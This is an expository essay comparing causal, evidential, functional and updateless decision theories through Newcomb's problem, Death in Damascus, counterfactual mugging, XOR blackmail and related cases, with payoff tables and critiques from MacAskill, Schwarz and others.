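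Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the calculators *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. They count causal dependence as a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, her writing depends on the result both causally and subjunctively. Correlation alone is not enough. The calculators in Paris and Tokyo may both happen to be pink, but the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the scribe had bought a green one. The relation does not require a common cause either, since two species on opposite sides of the universe could discover arithmetic independently and build calculators that give the same results.

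On this view, the dominance argument for taking both boxes is mistaken because it changes the chooser's act while holding the forecast fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator adding 6288 and 1048 displays 3159 although the sum is still 7336. Suppose a two-boxer has met a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. If asked what would have happened had she taken one box, she will say that she would have left with nothing, which could happen only if the perfect predictor had been wrong.

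A defender of CDT can reply that calculators do sometimes break. A predictor who is right 99% of the time is sometimes wrong, so the break she imagines is rare but possible. She doesn't expect it to happen, but imagines it to isolate what her own act contributes, just as an engineer might ask what one faulty display would do to a machine. The calculator example shows that there is a reason for the correlation between act and forecast, but not that she should evaluate her act by changing both.

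### The formula and its graph

All three theories recommend the act *a* with the highest expected value, but they calculate that value differently. In the formulas below, E stands for an expected value, V for the value of the outcome, Obs = x for what the agent has observed, P for her probabilities and G for her graph.

- EDT: E(V | Act = a, Obs = x)
- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

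The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation. It means setting a node to a value, cutting the arrows that lead into it, updating everything downstream and leaving the rest unchanged. CDT applies this operation to the agent's physical act, while FDT applies it to the output of her decision function, given her beliefs and observations. CDT also updates her probabilities on her observations, whereas FDT uses them only to determine which node to set. In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, she sees nothing that bears on the forecast, so this second difference does not matter.

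Someone following FDT would go through these steps:

1. Draw a graph of whatever is relevant to the outcome, with a node for the output of her decision function.
2. Draw arrows from this node to everything that depends on the output, such as her own act, her copies' acts and accurate forecasts of her.
3. Set the node to one of the available acts, and update everything downstream.
4. Calculate the expected value of the result.
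5. Do the same for each of the other acts, and perform the one with the highest figure.

The function takes as input a graph that contains a node for the function's own output. This isn't circular, because the agent only needs a label for the output and does not have to know its value in advance. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that it is possible to construct objects that contain accurate descriptions of themselves. A more serious gap is that the formula takes the graph as given, and nobody has a general method for finding out where the arrows from the output's node should go.

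In Newcomb's problem, the three theories use different graphs:

- *EDT* needs only correlations. Yudkowsky and Soares draw an arrow from the act to the chooser's predisposition, another from there to the forecast, and a third from the forecast to the opaque box. These arrows represent evidence and not causation. Learning that she takes one box tells her that she is predisposed to do so, and hence that the box is probably full.
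- *CDT* has arrows from the predisposition to both the act and the forecast, and from the forecast to the box. Setting the act cuts the arrow that leads into it, so the probability that the box is full stays the same.
- *FDT* puts the output of the decision function where CDT has the predisposition. Setting the output changes the act and the forecast together.

In all three graphs, the act and the contents of the box determine the payout. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, FDT gives one-boxing an expected payout of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. EDT gives the same figures, but FDT's calculation has the same form as CDT's.

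FDT's graph looks much like Spohn's, in which the decision causes both the forecast and the act. But Spohn's decision is an event in the chooser's mind that has to happen before the forecast. In FDT, the decision is the output of a function, which has no date, so the advice is the same even if, as Soares and Levinstein put it, the predictor made the forecast before the chooser was born.

A follower of FDT can foresee that she will take only the opaque box, so she is 99% sure that it is full. If this tempts her to take the other box too, she evaluates that option by setting the output of her function to "both boxes", and in that scenario the predictor has probably left the opaque box empty. Her confidence that it is full depends on the output being "one box", so it doesn't apply when the output is different.

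### Twins, voters and trips to the gym

In the dilemma between identical reasoners, the graph has a single function node with an arrow to each player's act. With Lewis's payoffs, setting the node to "cooperate" gives the player $1,000,000, and setting it to "defect" gives her $1,000. Hofstadter's argument lacked the premise that a player should judge an answer by what would happen if everyone reasoning alike gave it. FDT makes that premise a rule of choice. Yudkowsky had already presented timeless decision theory as a formal version of superrationality.

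EDT also recommends cooperating, but the two theories differ when players are alike for some other reason. If a shared gene is the only link between the choices of Nozick's twins, neither choice depends on the function that produces the other, so FDT recommends defecting.

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the reasoning to larger groups. Ten people can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If they all follow CDT and know this about one another, each votes only if she is already convinced that the other nine will. Ten followers of FDT vote, because each thinks the others' decisions depend on the same function as her own.

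The same argument is supposed to help a person coordinate with her later selves. Suppose she values getting fit, which requires a few dozen trips to the gym, at $1,000,000, and values skipping any one trip at $1,000. If she follows CDT, she skips today's trip because it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the later ones. If she follows FDT, she treats this week's decision and next week's as the same decision, and goes. This works only if the two occasions don't differ in any relevant way. If she is tired next week, or has a cold, her decision function gets a different input and can return a different output. The assumption is much safer for copies of a program than for a person over several months.

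### Lesions and cosmic rays

In 1969, Nozick challenged one-boxers to explain why they reject dominance reasoning in Newcomb's problem but accept it in the medical cases. Yudkowsky answers with a variant of the smoking lesion in which a gene makes people chew gum and gives them fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum lowers the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene, and from 11% to 8% among people without it. So everyone should chew gum, even though chewing it is a sign of the gene.

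Before the predictor examined her, an agent who follows CDT would bind herself to take one box if she could, but she would not bind herself to avoid gum, because that would not change whether she has the gene. Yudkowsky infers that the two problems differ in structure, even by CDT's standards. A two-boxer can accept this and still see no difference between them once the prediction has been made.

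FDT's graph for the smoking lesion contains the difference that Yudkowsky wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the lesion determines whether the agent likes smoking, and so which of two decision functions she is running, though she cannot tell which. Setting her function's output changes whether she smokes, but no arrow runs from that output to the lesion. Her chance of cancer is the same whichever output is set, so she smokes, as she would under CDT.

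Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the example. They argue that it requires the agent to be ignorant of her own desires. They also think it is unfair to EDT, because in a population that followed EDT nobody would smoke, so smoking would no longer be correlated with the lesion.

They prefer cases like this one. An agent may take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes her brain and makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a hospital check-up that costs $1,000. Suppose she is nearly certain that she will take the $1. Under EDT, she does take the $1, because taking the $100 would be strong evidence that a ray had struck her, in which case she would be $900 worse off on balance. Her belief therefore turns out to be accurate. Under CDT and FDT, she takes the $100, because neither her act nor the output of her function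 influences cosmic rays.

A defender of EDT could ask how she came to be so sure that she would take the smaller sum. If she had started out unsure which sum she would take, taking the $100 would not suggest a cosmic ray, and EDT would recommend it. The case shows that EDT can keep an agent in a bad habit, but not that EDT would have led her into it.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper retells an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man that he will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting, because their appointment was there.

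In Soares and Levinstein's version, Death predicted yesterday where the traveller would be, and has to go to the place he wrote down. His predictions are perfect. The traveller dies if she and Death are in the same city and lives otherwise. She values her life at $1,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1.

CDT's recommendation to her is unstable. Suppose she is 90% sure that she will stay. She should then be 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus, so staying is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 and fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899. Fleeing looks much better. But as she becomes convinced that she will flee, she also becomes convinced that Death will be in Aleppo, and then staying looks better.

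James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, thinks she should keep deliberating until the two options seem equally good. This happens when she thinks she is 50.05% likely to stay and 49.95% likely to flee. Joyce would then permit either act. Soares and Levinstein suppose that she decides by a mental coin toss with those odds, whose result Death can foresee. She dies either way, and almost half the time she has also spent a dollar to flee.

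Under FDT, the entry in Death's appointment book depends on the same decision function as the agent's movements. She dies wherever she goes, so she stays and saves the dollar. An EDT agent also stays, because fleeing would be perfect evidence that Death was in Aleppo.

The mistake is more expensive in Arif Ahmed's variant, where fleeing is free and a stranger offers to sell the traveller a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether she will buy it but not how it will land. If she lets the coin decide, she has an even chance of surviving, and the purchase is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. If she does not buy it, she is sure to die. Under CDT, however, Death's location is independent of hers, so at least one of the two cities always looks worth $500 or more, and she turns the coin down.

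Turning down the coin is hard to defend, although Soares and Levinstein grant that some other version of CDT might recommend buying it. They therefore added a case about dominance, where Spohn's unusual version of CDT might avoid the problem but no standard version can. The traveller may go to either city for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she can talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her.

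| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, both cities are better for her than the mountain, so CDT rules out the climb. She then dies in one of the cities and gets nothing. Under EDT and FDT, only the outcomes in which Death finds her matter, so she climbs to get the $500.

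Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem already accepts that a dominated act can be irrational even if the people who perform it do better. She may say the same about the mountain. Ahmed's coin is harder for her, because she cannot say that she was doomed whatever she did. But none of the three cases favours FDT over EDT, because EDT is right in all of them if FDT is.

| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
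|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes, because the act cannot affect the contents | Take one box, because this is good news about the contents | Take one box, because the forecast depends on the same function |
| Twin dilemma | Defect, because the act cannot affect the twin | Cooperate, because this is evidence that the twin will | Cooperate, because the twin computes the same function |
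| Smoking lesion | Smoke, because smoking does not cause the cancer | Refrain, because smoking is evidence of the lesion (but smoke if the tickle defence works) | Smoke, because the lesion does not depend on the function |
| Death in Damascus | No stable advice, because each option looks worse as she comes to expect it | Stay, because fleeing is evidence that Death is in Aleppo | Stay, because Death's book depends on the same function |

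When the agent's act is correlated only with things it causes, the three formulas give the same number. Most everyday decisions are roughly like this.

### When the agent's character is part of the problem

FDT's advice depends on what the graph places downstream of the function, and it is not always obvious what belongs there. In a case from the philosopher Andy Egan, someone can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and she does not want to die. Soares and Levinstein suggest that being a psychopath consists in being disposed to act in certain ways. Her decision function would then determine whether she is one, and she should not press the button. But they acknowledge that psychopathy could instead be a condition that partly controls what she does, like a lesion. In that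 case, no arrow would run from her function to the condition.

Joyce describes a case of this second kind, in which an assassin is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. A fifth of the population have a brain lesion that steadies their nerve but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss, which is worth −30. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit, which is worth 10. Not shooting is worth 0. Two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so the average result of shooting is about −17.

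Soares and Levinstein point out that the lesion cannot change what a mathematical function returns. It must affect the assassin in some other way, perhaps by sometimes making her shoot or hold back regardless of what FDT recommends. If the details are filled in one way, the people who do act on FDT's advice have the usual 20% chance of having the lesion. Shooting is then worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 to them, so FDT recommends it.

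On this account, people who shoot may end up worse off on average than people who don't. Soares and Levinstein answer that this is due to factors outside the function's control, but two-boxers say the same about the million dollars they never get. The answer may be right in both cases or only in one. Either way, the argument for FDT cannot rest on average winnings alone. It also depends on FDT's defenders being right about which things depend on the function.

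### Problems in which the theory loses

Yudkowsky claimed in 2009 that an agent using timeless decision theory would have no reason to change its theory, as long as its payoff depended on its decisions and not on the algorithm behind them. A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* replied by describing a tournament in which programs play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. Someone has to submit one program to a tournament where all the others use timeless decision theory, and each of those is as likely to meet another of its own kind as the newcomer.

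If the newcomer follows CDT, the others can expect 2.5 from cooperating (5 half the time and 0 half the time) and only 1 from defecting. So they cooperate, and the newcomer defects and gets 6. If the newcomer also uses timeless decision theory, everyone cooperates and the newcomer gets 5. Even a follower of timeless decision theory should therefore submit a program that follows CDT.

Yudkowsky called the dilemma interesting but placed it outside the class of problems the claim covered, because the other programs were responding to how the newcomer's decision depended on theirs, not just to what it decided. Yudkowsky added that the other programs might do better to defect against any newcomer that followed CDT, so that nobody would want to submit one. Yudkowsky said it was an open problem which side gets to set its strategy first in such a contest.

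Yudkowsky and Soares similarly claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on nothing about the agent except her behaviour in the problem at hand. They have no precise definition of fairness. Suppose a game punishes anyone who acts as a particular follower of FDT would. That follower always loses, while a follower of CDT may win, even though the payoff depends only on the act. They would like to compare her result with that of a CDT follower who must avoid acting as a copy of herself would, but they do not know how to find the corresponding problem in general.

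### Decision-rule graphs

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, compare the theories within a single graph. Each ordinary variable has an extra node for its *mechanism*, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's *decision rule*.

In Newcomb's problem, the ordinary nodes are the decision, the forecast and the payout, with arrows from the decision and the forecast to the payout. The decision rule has an arrow to the decision, and another to the mechanism that produces the forecast. The theories then differ in what they do to this graph:

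- EDT treats the decision as evidence. One-boxing is evidence about the decision rule, hence about the forecast, and hence about the payout.
- CDT sets the decision, which cuts its link to the decision rule. The forecast does not change.
- FDT sets the decision rule, which changes both the decision and the forecast.

This representation separates two differences between FDT and CDT. First, FDT evaluates whole decision rules without first updating on what the agent has observed. MacDermott and colleagues call such theories "updateless" and theories that do update "updateful". Second, FDT's arrows represent logical as well as physical dependence. A theory can have either feature without the other, which gives six theories in all.

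| | Newcomb's problem | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem without appealing to logical dependence, because it evaluates the chooser's decision rule instead of her act, and the rule physically influences the forecast. In the twin dilemma, both players have the same source code, compiled separately for each of them. If setting a player's rule means changing the physical result of her own compilation, her twin's rule stays the same and she should defect. FDT instead takes it to mean changing how that code compiles wherever anyone runs it, which changes her twin's rule too, so she should cooperate.

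So the twin dilemma is a better test of belief in logical dependence than Newcomb's problem, where someone might take one box merely because her rule helped to cause the forecast. Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a theory with this causal motivation as a rival to FDT. The theory treats predictors and simulations as relevant to a decision and does not update on certain observations, but it retains causal dependence. Sjölander's later model also relies on ordinary causation, and it measures how strong the influence on the forecast has to be. The graphs of MacDermott and colleagues leave this out.

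Applying each theory also requires different information. A follower of EDT can record what similar agents chose and what they got. For CDT, someone would have to assign acts to such agents at random, without the predictor foreseeing the assignments. For updateless CDT, they would have to assign decision rules at random instead. For FDT, one would have to know what the world would be like if every instance of a function returned a different output. MacDermott and colleagues know of no experiment that could show this, even in principle.

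They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute. It requires only correlations between decision rules and outcomes, and they find that it seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers consider doubtful, such as the smoking lesion. It should also avoid the cosmic ray problem. A ray that changes what an agent does doesn't change her decision rule, so following the rule "take the $100" is no evidence that a ray has struck her.

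## From 2009: policies for situations the agent can already see

In the standard version of Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer does not know what is in the opaque box and hopes to find a million dollars there. If the box were glass, she would already know the money was there, and the usual advice is to take the other $1,000 as well. Some theorists disagree because they think her decision procedure helps settle which situations arise, and that she should take this into account even after seeing which one did. This is the strongest form of the claim, because it can require her to give up money, or in one example her life, for the sake of outcomes she knows did not happen.

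### Two transparent boxes

In Drescher's version of the problem, both boxes are transparent, so the rule for filling them has to specify what the chooser sees. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if it predicts that she would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing that both boxes are full.

Suppose she sees that both boxes are full. Under CDT, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000. EDT gives the same figures, because she already knows what the boxes hold and her choice gives her no further evidence about them. Both theories therefore recommend taking both boxes, and agents who follow either theory will almost always find the large box empty.

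If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the four possible policies have these values before she looks:

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

FDT recommends acting on the best of these policies, so an agent who follows it leaves the $1,000 behind even though she can see the million. In the exchange MIRI published in 2017, Soares defends this choice by arguing that only an agent who would make it gets to see two full boxes.

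A two-boxer can accept every figure in the table. She will say that the table shows which policy would have been good to have, but that someone looking at a full box still has to compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000. Neither side has miscalculated, but they differ in whether they calculate from before or after the observation.

Another difficulty for EDT is that its followers will pay not to look. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes a chooser facing the usual opaque box, whose contents the experimenters will reveal unless she pays them $1. If she learns the contents, EDT will have her take both boxes whatever they are, so the predictor has probably left the opaque box empty. If she stays ignorant, EDT will have her take only the opaque box, which is then probably full. She pays the dollar to stop her later self from making a choice that she now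 thinks is bad. An agent who sticks to the best policy has no reason to pay, because seeing the contents would not change her choice.

### Why rank whole policies

*Updateless choice* means ranking whole policies by the probabilities the agent had before she observed anything, and then performing the act that the best policy assigns to what she has in fact observed. Dai's proposal of 2009 works this way. If π is a policy and x is something the agent might observe, the value of the policy is

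V(π) = Σ P(x if π) × v(x, π)

Here P(x if π) is the probability that she observes x if π is her policy, and v(x, π) is her expected payoff if she observes x and has that policy. The "if" has different meanings in causal, evidential and logical theories.

Most decisions meet two conditions that make this formula unnecessary. The first is that what the agent observes does not depend on her policy. The second is that her payoff after observing x depends only on what she does then, not on what she would have done after observing something else. The sum then splits into one term for each observation, and the best policy picks the best act for each. She would choose the same acts by updating her probabilities on what she saw and ranking the acts available to her. The transparent boxes violate the first condition, because her chance of seeing a full box depends on what she would do if she saw one.

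*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) gives an example in which it seems foolish to go on using old probabilities. Someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. By her earlier probabilities, the avocado sandwich has the higher expected utility, yet she should obviously choose hummus. Abram Demski, whose comments on a draft had prompted the example, replied that one should use the earlier probabilities to rank policies rather than sandwiches. Suppose she was 70% sure that she would prefer avocado, and that her preferred sandwich is worth 1 and the other 0. The policy "always choose avocado" is then worth 0.7, and "choose whichever I turn out to prefer" is worth 1.

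An updateless agent uses what she sees to find out which part of her policy applies, but she still takes into account what the policy does in cases she now knows are not her own. Demski compares this with a one-player game drawn as a tree of chance events and moves. The updateless agent wants the strategy with the highest expected value from the start of the tree. A follower of CDT also requires the strategy to be the best from each later point, which rules out leaving the $1,000 when she can see that the box is full.

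The main argument for the earlier standpoint, which also motivates Meacham's cohesive decision theory, is that the agent would have bound herself to the best policy if she could have. A critic will reply that she never did, and that a commitment she only would have made does not bind her as a promise might.

### A coin that has already landed

The two standpoints differ more in *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009), a post on LessWrong. An honest and accurate predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid $100 on tails. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks her for the $100. The coin has landed tails, and she is only now hearing about the arrangement. She will never meet the predictor again.

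Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, while updateless decision theory recommends paying. Her policy has no influence on the coin, so what she observes does not depend on it. The second condition is the one that fails, because her payoff after heads depends on what she would do after tails.

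Paying is harder to accept than taking only one transparent box. The one-boxer leaves with a million dollars, whereas the agent here leaves $100 poorer and would have benefited only if the coin had landed the other way. Nesov also rules out the possibility that someone like her collects the $10,000 elsewhere, by stipulating that even if quantum physics implies many branching worlds, the coin lands tails in nearly all of them.

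Readers of the post looked for more familiar examples. One imagined a woman who is out when only two lottery tickets remain, one of which will win $10,000. Her neighbour buys one of them for her for $100. The ticket loses, and the neighbour asks her for the $100. Many people would pay, but they might do so out of friendship or to encourage future favours, and Nesov's agent has neither reason.

In a reply to MacAskill, someone who worked at MIRI described a closer case, in which a predictor offers an agent two-to-one odds on a fair coin. If the agent wins, the predictor pays only if it predicts that she would have paid after losing. A policy of paying lost bets gains her an average of 50 cents per dollar staked. If she thinks it irrational to pay once she has lost, and the predictor knows this, she will never collect when she wins.

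The predictor could also make the same offer whichever way the coin lands, asking for $100 and then giving her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. People who would pay in both cases always end up $9,900 richer, and people who would refuse in both always get nothing. This removes the luck but also changes the problem, because a follower of EDT who expects to decide the same way in both cases now has a reason to pay. Her paying is evidence that she will get the $10,000, whereas in Nesov's version, paying after tails is not evidence of any reward.

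Another objection, from a commenter, involves a rival predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first one. Let p be the chance, before anything happens, that the agent meets the rival instead. A policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. The agent now knows that she has met the first predictor, but an updateless agent may not use this to dismiss the rival. Defenders of paying answered that such a rival is very unlikely. But before the agent met the first predictor, she had no more reason to expect it than the rival. An updateless agent needs to know which earlier probabilities to use, and whether she should pay can depend on how far back she goes.

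### A letter about termites

In both cases so far, CDT and EDT recommend the same action, and the best policy recommends a different one. In *XOR blackmail*, CDT and EDT recommend different actions. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the house has termites and predicts whether she would pay if she got a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter if either the house has no termites and she would pay, or the house has termites and she would refuse. She has just received the letter, which explains all this.

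If the predictor is infallible, there are four possibilities:

| Her policy | The house has termites | The house has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter; she loses $1,000,000 | Letter; she loses $1,000 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter; she loses $1,000,000 | No letter; she loses nothing |

A follower of EDT has the letter in her hand, so she compares the two cells that contain a letter. She pays, because paying would mean she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing would mean she loses $1,000,000. A follower of CDT refuses, because she reasons that she either has termites or does not, and paying leaves her $1,000 poorer in both cases.

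Someone ranking policies compares the two rows. Let t be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. Paying costs t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000 on average, and refusing costs t × $1,000,000. If t is 10%, paying costs $100,900 and refusing costs $100,000. The payer has termites just as often as the refuser. Her policy only makes the letter come to healthy houses instead of infested ones. Soares and Levinstein also count the $1,000 payment when the payer's house has termites, even though no letter would arrive then. This does not change which policy is better.

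Soares notes that the problem still works with a predictor that is 99% accurate, or perhaps even 51%, if termites cost sufficiently more than the payment.

EDT goes wrong here because it ranks acts after the letter has arrived. A follower of EDT who chose her policy beforehand would refuse to pay, since having a policy of paying is no evidence that the house is sound.

| What the agent has observed | CDT | EDT | Best policy chosen in advance |
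|---|---|---|---|
| Two full boxes | Take both | Take both | Take one |
| The coin landed tails | Keep the $100 | Keep the $100 | Pay the $100 |
| The letter about termites | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR blackmail supports this charge, but they think a case without an exotic predictor supports it better. In that case, captors have tossed a coin and will torture their prisoner if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red or green. The chance of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. The prisoner forgets the first round before the second. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that the light is red in any later round. Paying cannot protect him, but it makes a red light weaker evidence of torture, so EDT recommends it. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge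 that this result depends on a disputed view about what people should believe after losing their memory.

### Choices that make a situation inconsistent

Soares uses the termite case to explain what it could mean for an agent to affect a situation she is already in. A deterministic program that compares several acts will perform only one of them, and any complete description in which it performs another contains a contradiction. In Soares's view, all decisions have their effect this way. A programmer writes code that searches for the best act so that the code's returning a worse one would be a contradiction.

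If the predictor is infallible, this also applies to what the agent observes. She cannot decide whether the house has termites, but her procedure determines which of the four possibilities are consistent. If she is a refuser, the letter cannot come when there are no termites.

She may object that the letter has come, and that for all she knows there are no termites. Soares suggests that she should reason as if she were not yet sure that her situation is consistent. To decide whether to send a letter to a sound house, the predictor had to work out what she would do in a hypothetical case where she held the letter and had no termites. If she would refuse, that case contradicts the predictor's rule, so the letter never goes to a sound house. Soares writes that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked, which is sufficient".

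Levinstein compares this with a standard method in game theory, working backwards from the last move. Players may have to consider what they would do at a stage that rational players would never reach, and their answer helps explain why nobody reaches it.

Unlike the argument that a chooser may be a simulation, Soares's account does not require the predictor to create a second mind, because the hypothetical agent can be just a step in the predictor's reasoning. The account needs only the premise that one procedure determines both what the real agent does and what the predictor concluded about the hypothetical one. Some of its defenders put this confusingly. In a reply to Schwarz, a LessWrong user called dxu wrote that a blackmail victim's decision whether to pay determines whether she is real or merely hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could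 change this. That seems correct, since anyone who is deliberating exists, but Soares's account does not depend on dxu's claim.

Soares's correspondent in the exchange also objected that FDT may be best in advance, but someone who cares about her own future should do whatever is best given what she has since learned. Soares replied that even CDT favours committing now to follow FDT in problems that begin later. For problems that have already begun, Soares offered a blackmail case in which a researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI system's original source code and can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. The virus stops only if the system pays the researcher $100 million, and the researcher will release it only if confident that the system will pay. The system can rewrite itself before the release, but only after the researcher has obtained the code. A system that follows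 CDT remains one that pays, while a system that follows FDT refuses, which makes it a poor target.

Soares conceded that this argument would not persuade a true follower of CDT, whose theory is internally consistent. It is meant for people who have not yet chosen a theory and who think it is bad for an agent to be so easy to exploit.

The contradictions also depend on a predictor who never errs. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, a two-boxer can face a full box and take both boxes without contradiction. One reader of MacAskill's critique therefore suggested that the purpose of decisions is to make bad outcomes *unlikely*. That is a reasonable aim for someone choosing a policy, but it is less reassuring to an agent who can see that the unlikely outcome has occurred.

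### A visible bomb

MacAskill devised a case with this feature. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to see which box she would take. It put the bomb in the left box if it predicted that she would take the right one, and left both empty otherwise. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note saying that it had predicted "right", so the bomb is on the left. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will predict her choices again.

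CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the left box and burning to death, because if the agent's procedure returned "left", it would also have returned "left" in the simulation, and there would almost certainly have been no bomb.

Let D be the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as her life. If her policy is to take the left box even when she sees the bomb, she loses her life only if the predictor errs, so her average loss is D divided by a trillion trillion. If her policy is to take the right box, her average loss is almost exactly $100. The left-box policy is better if D is below $10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If she would not trade her life for any finite sum, she pays the $100 even if she is updateless.

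MacAskill objects that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best outcome. Several readers replied that the principle also forbids paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker case once the passenger is safe in town. MacAskill, who defends global CDT, can accept that implication.

Demski replied that the error rate is part of the decision problem. An agent who would take the left box has odds of a trillion trillion to one of doing better than an agent who would not. Complaining about the single exception is like losing a bet at excellent odds and then saying it was foolish to bet. The reader who worked at MIRI compared the complaint to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

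These comparisons leave out the hard part of the case, which is that MacAskill's agent can still walk away for $100. The gambler and the passengers have nothing left to decide. A gambler who could safely refuse to pay a lost bet would be a closer comparison, but whether that gambler has reason to pay is the question in dispute.

Demski also thinks that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it. If the description contains only a bomb on one side and a $100 fee on the other, FDT, like CDT and EDT, recommends paying the fee. Under CDT and EDT, this bare choice is the same problem as MacAskill's full story, but under FDT it is not. The dispute is therefore over the standpoint from which to judge the choice, since both sides can agree on the error rate, the $100 and the value of the agent's life.

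But part of the calculation depends on what the *simulated* agent saw, which MacAskill left open. If she saw two empty boxes, she would have taken the left one for free. The bomb then means that the predictor made its rare mistake, and the best policy is "left if there is no bomb, right if there is one". FDT and CDT agree in that case. They disagree only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

In that case the real agent cannot tell whether she is the simulation, and a purely selfish agent might still choose the right box. If she is the simulation, she will stop existing whatever she does, and if she is real, the left box will kill her. The reader who made this point noted that updateless decision theory cannot represent such selfish values, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". Another reader answered that even a selfish agent would commit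 to the left box before opening her eyes. The first reader replied that the agent had not actually made that commitment, and that he or she could not see why taking the right box would then be irrational.

The horror of the example may also distort people's judgement, since most would refuse $100 to press a button with a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. A reader therefore proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. A policy of taking the left box is then cheaper on average if the predictor errs less than about 9% of the time. Many people will find it less absurd to stick to that policy, though an agent who sees the fine in the left box and takes that box anyway still pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100.

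Her choice can still affect which box she opens, and so whether she lives, but it cannot both make this forecast correct and save her. If she takes the left box, the predictor was wrong about her, and the link between her procedure and the forecast failed the one time she needed it.

### Blackmail for a dollar

Schwarz's blackmail victim, who could avoid ruin by paying $1, is in a similar position. Schwarz stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, so someone who would refuse to pay can still receive a demand.

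FDT's verdict here depends on numbers that Schwarz does not give. Suppose that ruin would cost the victim $1,000,000, and that the blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay and mistakenly approaches a fraction e of those who would refuse. A policy of paying then costs $1, and a policy of refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, which is less only if e is below one in a million. At an error rate of one in a thousand, refusing costs $1,000 on average, and a follower of FDT should pay like everyone else. So some of the apparent disagreement may be about the calculation.

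If the blackmailer is accurate enough, the remaining disagreement is about the standpoint from which to judge a decision theory. A commenter on Schwarz's blog argued that the cases in which followers of FDT do worse are impossible if the predictor is perfect and rare if it is not. Schwarz accepted that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. But he prefers to test a theory by how well it does in a wide range of decision problems, no matter how they came about, and by that test selfish followers of CDT usually do better.

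Schwarz also pointed out that FDT, oddly, values refusal mainly for situations in which no demand ever arrives and the victim therefore refuses nothing. This is a problem if she is ranking acts, but less of one if she is ranking policies, because someone can have the policy "refuse if anyone blackmails me" without ever being blackmailed. Once the demand has arrived, though, her procedure can affect only whether she pays.

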